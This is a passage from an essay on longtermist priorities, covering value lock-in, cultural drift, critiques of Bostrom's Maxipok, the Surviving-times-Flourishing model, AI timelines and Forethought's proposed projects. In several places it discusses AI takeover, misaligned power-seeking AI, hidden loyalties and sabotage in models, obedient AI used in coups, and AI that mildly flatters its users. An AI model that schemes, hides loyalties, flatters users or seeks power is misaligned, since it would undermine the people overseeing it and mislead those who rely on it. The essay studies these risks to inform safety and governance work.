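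Finnveden et al. admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Hanson presses this point, noting that software can be copied forever but still "rots", and that firms and nations outlive their members but still change their values. Software often rots because the systems around it change, so a regime that stopped all other change might avoid this problem. That would make lock-in easiest for people who care least about discovery and growth.

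Error correction also relies on copies failing independently. If a thousand AI judges share a hidden flaw, their unanimous vote is no more reliable than one judge's. Finnveden et al. say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to an attack that a divided one would survive.

Rival countries could try to achieve similar permanence by building AI to enforce a treaty, but each would have to check that the other had not tampered with it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard this could be. Contestants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked correct and passed its tests but would accept fake warheads as real. A country that used such software could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

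### From temporary power to permanent power

MacAskill lists seven developments that could make early events matter for a very long time. The first four in the table give people more control over the future, and the other three protect their plans from disruption.

| Development | What it could remove |
|---|---|
| Institutions run by AI | Officials who ignore or reinterpret the founders' aims |
| Immortality | The replacement of old leaders by new ones |
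| Designed people and AI systems | Children who disagree with their parents |
| Control over one's own beliefs and desires | Changes of mind |
| Extremely advanced technology | Upheaval from new inventions, natural disasters and bad forecasts |
| Global concentration of power | Pressure from rivals |
| Defence that is much easier than attack | Conquest |

The first settlement of space combines several of these. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Later trade might change who owns what, but the original division would still affect the result. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The sun gives out about two billion times as much energy in an hour as humanity uses in a year, so his claim that settlement could begin soon depends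 on AI causing an enormous industrial expansion first.

Temporary control can become permanent in stages. In the Forethought essay's example, a world government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If every stage carries a 10% risk of failure, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take about ten thousand years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of never failing is about 81%. Permanent control therefore depends on rulers getting better at keeping power faster than new threats appear. Twentieth-century dictators tried to do this too, but AI could make each improvement easier to preserve.

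MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how valuable the future will be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. The essay gives no calculation for either estimate. The strongest support for them is the number of separate ways an outcome could become permanent, but several of these depend on the same assumption of explosive technological progress.

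### What has lasted so far

A Happier World's *What is value lock-in?* recounts that Confucianism began when many schools of thought were competing in China. It has lasted about 2,500 years, and the Chinese state used its texts to select officials until 1905. The Catholic Church is nearly two thousand years old. Japan's imperial family has reigned for about 1,500 years, although others have held the real power for most of that time.

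These institutions survived partly by changing. The Catholic Church accepted slavery for centuries and now condemns it. The US Constitution of 1787 protected slaveholders, but amendments later abolished slavery and gave women the vote. In 1787, John Adams predicted that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". MacAskill thinks the founders' liberal values might last that long if the United States leads in AI and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces. Less than 250 years later, the founders would recognise some of their ideals but might reject much of what people now take them to mean.

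Famous survivors also give a misleading picture of how long institutions usually last. Most of Confucianism's early rivals disappeared, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. There are better historical examples of people permanently destroying a tradition than permanently preserving one. A crusade that began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350.

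Finnveden and his co-authors reply that past institutions faced invasion, rebellion, death and new technology, and that advanced AI might remove all four. Removing only one may achieve little. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The historical record is strong evidence that people cannot keep their values fixed for thousands of years with human officials and written rules, but it is much weaker evidence about a world without any of the familiar sources of change.

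### What advanced AI changes

Only one of the six cases needs AI to begin, but AI could make most of them faster or harder to reverse. Competition that takes centuries among people could take months among digital minds. A dictator could replace the officials who might betray him with AI. A society could spread its moral mistakes across the galaxy before anyone recognised them, and an error like slavery could outlast every attempt at reform if machines enforced it. Without advanced AI, most of these losses would happen slowly or leave people some chance of recovery.

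Caplan's permanent dictatorship does not strictly require AI, and Finnveden and his co-authors agree that the right combination of other technologies might be enough. But such a regime would still depend on many human officials. People could also settle other stars without advanced AI, and their claims might be just as permanent if defence were easy. Settlement would probably take much longer, however, so later generations would have more time to decide who should own what.

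Some permanent losses have already happened without AI. Nobody can bring back the Cathars, and farming destroyed many unrecorded ways of life. These were real losses, but people remained free to develop new religions and ways of living.

AI could also speed up value drift instead of ending it. If AI systems gave people whatever they wanted while new drugs and brain technology made those wants easy to change, each generation might approve of one more small change, until people held values that the first generation would have hated. This could happen without anyone locking in a set of values.

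The same technology could help a drifting society correct itself, because preserved digital minds from an earlier time could be the outsiders it lacks. People could consult these minds without having to obey them. Some of the advice would be bad, and much would depend on whose minds people had chosen to preserve. A planter from 1750 would have argued against abolition, while someone enslaved on his plantation would have argued for it.

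## What this does to the case for putting AI first

People who want to "put AI first" may be making any of three claims. They may think that alignment is the most important work for the long-term future. They may think that AI in general matters most, including who controls it and what people use it for. Or they may think that reducing the risk of human extinction matters most, and that AI is the most likely cause. Many people hold all three views, but someone can hold one without another. For example, trying to keep generals from using obedient AI in a coup prioritises AI but not alignment. Someone who works on engineered pandemics may care most about preventing extinction without making AI their priority.

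A permanent dictatorship, cultural drift and the moral mistakes of a comfortable society could ruin the future without killing everyone, so they count against putting extinction prevention first. They also count against putting alignment first if alignment only means that AI does what its developers intend, because such AI could serve a dictator or carry out a moral mistake. They are much weaker evidence against putting work on AI in general first, since advanced AI could speed up most of these losses or make them permanent.

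The largest danger is also not always the best one for the next person to work on. Thousands of people may already be working on it, or nobody may know how to help.

### Surviving times Flourishing

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell offer a simple way to compare these kinds of work:

expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

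Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, on a scale where a best feasible future is worth 1.

Suppose Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, so the future's value is their product, 0.08. Raising Surviving by 0.1 would add 0.01, while raising Flourishing by 0.1 would add 0.08. Even removing every risk to survival would add only 0.02, the same as raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125. Raising Flourishing to 1 would add 0.72, 36 times as much as removing every risk to survival.

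This comparison favours Flourishing, because ten points may be much harder to gain in one factor than in the other. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 increases Surviving by an eighth, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles Flourishing. The last column of the table shows how much Flourishing would have to rise to do as much good as a one-point rise in Surviving from 0.8.

| Flourishing | Gain from ten more points of Surviving | Gain from ten more points of Flourishing | Points of Flourishing worth one point of Surviving |
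|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

When Flourishing is 0.1, work on it is more valuable than the same effort spent on Surviving if it gains more than an eighth as many points. A team that could gain either one point of Surviving or a tenth of a point of Flourishing should therefore choose Surviving. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. He thinks Flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem, but probably harder to make progress on. Forethought says that if the argument fails, this difficulty would be the reason.

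The table also shows how much depends on the theory of value. Someone with an easygoing view might put Flourishing at 0.8 and consider a ten-point gain in Surviving and a ten-point gain in Flourishing equally valuable.

A low figure for Flourishing does not change which threat to survival deserves the most work. If someone could cut the risk of AI takeover by three percentage points or the risk of a fatal pandemic by one, the work on AI would be three times as valuable whether Flourishing is 0.8 or 0.01, because a lower figure reduces the value of both in the same proportion. A low figure may therefore lower the priority of alignment relative to work on values and institutions, but it is no reason to switch from alignment to another threat to survival, such as asteroids.

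The two factors also don't separate AI risks from other risks. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. A world dictatorship that arose this century and destroyed nearly all value would also count as a failure to survive. Cultural drift that did the same damage in three hundred years would count as a failure to flourish, because Surviving covers only this century.

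### Saving the world in a way that makes it worse

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By existential catastrophe he means premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Assadi and MacAskill (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that following Maxipok can do harm. They imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons and a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. Maxipok implies that we should create a strong world government to remove this risk, even though the government would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

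To see what the rule leaves out, Assadi and MacAskill split the effect of any action into two parts:

existential impact = change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without the action

trajectory impact = chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action × change in the value of the future

Suppose the future without the world government is worth 1 if nobody destroys it. The government's existential impact is then +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so overall the government makes the future worse by 0.04.

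Ignoring trajectory impact would be safe if every future we could bring about were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. Assadi and MacAskill call this assumption "Dichotomy". It might be true because decent societies tend to become excellent ones, or because there is a low limit on how much value a future can have, and they doubt both for reasons much like those in "No Easy Eutopia". It might also be true because the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other likely use. They are agnostic about this and cite conflicting evidence. A few people report hours of joy worth more than years of ordinary life, but each doubling of light or sound tends to feel like the same-sized increase, which suggests that feelings may not reach such extremes.

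Their main reply is that people will probably divide up the resources. If groups that make the best use of matter control 30% of the galaxies, and other groups produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 0.3. Raising that share to 31% would do an enormous amount of good without preventing a catastrophe.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, thinks division could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose ten thousand groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their resources well. The share used well will almost certainly be between 9% and 11%, so the most useful thing anyone can do is make sure civilisation survives until the division. This argument works if the groups are independent. But they might all consult similar AI advisers or descend from a few early settlers, and then one early decision could change the overall share used well.

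Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the paper's target in a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, so Cotton-Barratt argues that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, not by whether it is true. He also suggests that most permanent changes with predictable bad effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Finally, he complains that Assadi and MacAskill never show that people who followed their alternative would do better.

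He is right that one counterexample can't show how often a rule fails. But if most bad lock-ins count as existential catastrophes, as his defence assumes, then a follower of Maxipok should already be working on dictatorship, space settlement and the rights of digital minds. The disagreement would then be largely about labels, except over losses of 5% or 50%, and nobody has good evidence about how common those will be.

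Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia could all promise not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

### Does anything except extinction last?

People who give great weight to the distant future, often called longtermists, have another reason to focus on extinction. Extinction is permanent, while most human achievements fade. Michelle Hutchinson gives this reason in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). She thinks the effects of what people do tend to "wash out" over years, and even more over centuries. She therefore finds it hard to believe that anyone can predictably improve the world of a trillion years from now except by keeping humanity alive.

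The usual case for alignment assumes that who is in charge matters for a very long time. Hutchinson doubts this. If she is right, preventing extinction should become a higher priority and alignment a lower one. Assadi and MacAskill point out that someone who thinks only the survival of civilisation has lasting effects should worry about disasters that leave no civilisation at all, whereas an AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of machines.

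MacAskill thinks there is a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, partly because intelligent life might evolve again after a pandemic. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though he gives a lower figure for events with predictable effects.

He also expects humans to survive most AI takeovers until at least 2100. Keeping all of present civilisation going takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight interest in humans would be enough to keep some of them alive. Another participant replied that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. Survival in a reserve would be little comfort to people who wanted humanity to shape the future, but it matters a great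 deal to anyone mainly concerned about the deaths of people alive today.

Preventing extinction is also less unusual in its long-term effects than it seems. Preventing it this decade has an enormous effect on the distant future only if the risk is high now and later becomes very low. Otherwise people have just postponed it. As Ben Millwood pointed out in the same discussion, those who expect the risk to fall usually expect space settlement to protect humanity, because no single disaster could reach every colony. But settlement could protect the colonists' institutions and ideas in the same way. Hutchinson replied to a similar argument that faster probes launched later might overtake the first ones, which would reduce the earliest settlers' influence.

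She now gives somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction, and admits that she may be following fashion. She attributes the wider shift partly to real changes, citing evidence that AI understands human requests better than many people expected and her worry that the American government now respects the separation of powers less. She also suspects that concentration of power has become a popular cause partly because many people find it easier to believe in than extinction.

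### Would alignment only delay the loss?

Hanson's view of human descendants suggests another reason to lower the priority of alignment. Engineers might solve alignment and humanity might avoid a takeover. But if people's values then drift, over several thousand years, as far from today's as the AI's would have been, the engineers will only have delayed the loss.

How much this matters depends on whether anything stops the drift. Let *d* be the chance per century that drift destroys nearly everything of value, and *g* the chance per century that society reaches a good state that will last. If both stay constant:

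chance that the good state comes first = *g* ÷ (*g* + *d*)

If *g* is 1% and *d* is 2%, the chance is one in three, and preventing a takeover is worth a third of what it would be without drift. If *g* is zero, society has 5,000 good years on average before the loss. That is 0.5% of a million-year future, but it is about as long as recorded history, and most people would think it well worth having.

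The same discount applies to preventing pandemics and nuclear wars, and to improving laws that a later generation would abandon. So the delay argument favours work on whatever would bring about a good and lasting state, and advanced AI is one of the few things that could make any state last. Someone who accepts the argument might reasonably leave alignment research, but would probably end up working on what AI should preserve.

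One part of the argument applies specifically to AI. Since an AI takeover would probably not end civilisation, the long-term value of alignment is the difference in value between what humans would build and what the AI would build. That difference is small if drift would make human descendants almost as alien as the AI. But if humans keep a few things that matter, such as consciousness and sympathy, it could be nearly as large as the difference between a good future and no future.

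Solving alignment also doesn't give humanity control over its future. If Garfinkel is right that no generation chooses the future while competition is strong, then AI systems that faithfully serve rival companies and armies could leave people as unable to choose it as Stone Age foragers were. Misaligned AI would probably make this worse by adding competitors that nobody can instruct. Once very capable AI exists, solving alignment looks necessary for a good outcome in most of the six cases, but far from sufficient.

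### Decades against centuries

The simplest reason to keep AI first is that it will probably arrive before the slower dangers do. MacAskill's short essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) says the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at everything) is beginning now. But Hanson expects population decline to be well advanced before that happens.

A rough forecast is enough for this comparison. In the earlier projection, the Amish match a shrinking mainstream in number after roughly 220 years. If AI that could transform society had only a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance of it arriving within that time would be 89%. For drift to be more likely to come first, the yearly chance would have to be below about 0.3%. Hanson could answer that the chance will fall as innovation slows, but the slowdown would have to begin early.

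AI could also shorten the other timetables. Forethought's *Our research* suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Decisions that might otherwise have been spread over several generations could then come at about the same time, including who may settle space, what rights digital minds have and whether one government can disarm the rest.

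Aligned AI might help with these decisions too. It could model the effects of a treaty, detect corruption, or do in a month the moral philosophy that would take people a century. One possible plan, then, is to solve alignment now and leave everything else to the AI. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant accepts that less urgent work can wait, but only if someone will actually do it later, and thinks people overstate the case for waiting. Some choices also have to be made before a trustworthy AI adviser exists, including whether to let one company control the first one, and a ruler who has already seized power may not want its advice.

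In 2026, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a conversation that gives further reasons to work on AI besides the risk of extinction. MacAskill discusses the dispositions that developers give AI systems. If hundreds of millions of people take advice from a few models, a mild tendency to flatter or discourage doubt could affect how well society corrects its mistakes, even if no AI ever disobeyed anyone.

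### How the date changes the work

If AI is coming soon, the case for working on AI takeover rather than anything else might seem stronger. In Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and MacAskill examine this using three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

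Preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated that value by multiplying four guesses about what happens if there is no takeover:

- People avoid extreme concentration of power, meaning that fewer than 20 people control nearly everything.
- They avoid other catastrophes, such as great wars and engineered pandemics.
- Enough of those with power start with good enough values.
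- They reflect on those values and bargain with one another without serious failures.

| AI research fully automated by | Value of the future without takeover (Taylor) | Value of the future without takeover (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both put the highest value on the middle date. If AI comes very early, they worry that a small group will seize control while governments are unprepared. If it comes late, they think China is more likely to lead, which they expect would leave power more concentrated. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

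By these figures, cutting takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers who can start at once may achieve the larger cut, because there is more risk left to remove if AI arrives early. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Taylor and MacAskill therefore suggest that direct work on takeover should plan for AI arriving in the earlier part of a range from two to ten years away, and that funding should plan for the later part.

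Work to improve the future if AI takeover is avoided, by contrast, achieves nothing if a takeover happens, and they expect the chance of avoiding one to be higher if AI comes later. They therefore tentatively favour focusing this work on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now. Even if two people agree about how bad each outcome would be, the one who expects AI very soon has a reason to choose alignment over governance, and the one who expects it in the 2040s has a reason to choose governance.

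The numbers deserve little confidence. Taylor and MacAskill say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. Their estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mainly because Taylor gives a 57% chance that enough powerful people will have good enough values and MacAskill gives 16%. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point adds about a quarter of a point of value by her estimate, but only about a twentieth of a point by his. They could therefore reasonably choose different careers.

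### A place to stop on the way

As an alternative to aiming only at survival, MacAskill proposes viatopia, a society able to guide itself towards a nearly ideal future. In Forethought's essay on the idea, he compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society looks like and try to build it, and later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. "Protopians", a term from the writer Kevin Kelly, distrust grand visions and fix the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill has some sympathy for them but thinks if many enormous problems arrived at once, they would have no way to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare.

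The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for the equivalent for whole societies. His earlier sketch included a low risk of catastrophe and a wide choice of futures. His provisional list adds material abundance, scientific knowledge, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It also includes giving better arguments a chance to win, and making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

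Viatopia gives people who disagree about the ideal future something to cooperate on, and it explains why someone would worry about both drift and lock-in. It is less helpful when items on the list conflict. The strong world government in Assadi and MacAskill's example would lower the risk of catastrophe but close off many futures, so a supporter of viatopia could argue for or against it. MacAskill has left the details for later essays.

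### What people propose to do

Assadi and MacAskill want longtermists to look beyond existential risk to "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A great many decisions might meet this low threshold if people could measure them. Their more specific suggestions are to delay some irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and to put expiry dates on major treaties.

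MacAskill gives a longer list in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. Leaving aside AI takeover and engineered pandemics, he would give priority to six areas:

- preventing autocracy after AGI
- governing the projects that build superintelligence
- governing deep space
- deciding what values and character AI should have
- working out what rights AI systems should have
- improving AI as an aid to reasoning, coordination and decisions

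Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists eight projects that someone could start now to pursue such aims, roughly in order of how excited Forethought's staff are about them. The right-hand column of the table shows the dangers each project seems most likely to reduce.

| Project | What it would do | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI character evaluation | Test how models behave under pressure and compare this with what their developers promised | Loss of influence to obedient AI, coups |
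| Automated macrostrategy | Train and test AI on large strategic and philosophical questions | Moral mistakes |
| AI security assessment | Look for sabotage and hidden loyalties in models | Coups, dictatorship |
| Deals with AI | Offer misaligned models credible rewards for admitting it and helping | Takeover by misaligned AI |
| Tools for shared reasoning | Track whether public figures' claims and predictions turn out to be true | Moral mistakes, failures to notice drift |
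| Tools for coordination | Help rivals negotiate and check agreements without revealing secrets | Unwanted competition, war |
| A space governance institute | Study who may claim resources beyond Earth, and when | Permanent division of space, races to settle it |
| A coalition of AI researchers | Organise staff to refuse work if developers cross agreed red lines | Coups, concentration of power |

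All eight projects concern AI or would use it, but only the proposed deals are mainly about misaligned AI seeking power. The list therefore supports putting AI first much more than putting alignment first. None directly addresses falling birth rates or the shortage of independent cultures that worries Hanson. Someone convinced by his argument would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to the small experimental communities he wants to encourage.

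Several projects have to happen soon to be worth doing. AI companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace, so a threat to walk out would carry weight today but little once AI can do their jobs. Getting good advice from automated macrostrategy even three to six months earlier could matter, because people might make the largest decisions in those months. The space institute is more speculative because Forethought is unsure whether space will matter before late in the transition, although it suggests considering a moratorium on interstellar travel that might last until 2100.

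Forethought is working on AI character and space governance. Its space programme is a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one or two more staff. Other groups still focus on extinction. In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, Tobias Häberli announced that Pivotal, which also runs an AI safety fellowship, was starting one on defence against biological threats. He described the new fellowship as more directly about preventing extinction than most AI safety work.

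These efforts are small compared with the work on alignment. In the same discussion, MacAskill guessed that the communities most concerned with these questions put 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power. This is one person's impression, not a count of grants. If it is roughly right, an additional researcher could do more good working on concentration of power than on alignment, even if misaligned AI is several times as dangerous.

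Some of the people who make such choices may already agree. In February 2026, MacAskill asked participants at the Existential Security Summit where they would send one highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked concentration of human power through AI first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI, ahead of biological risks. Space governance came last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that those who chose to respond may not have been typical.
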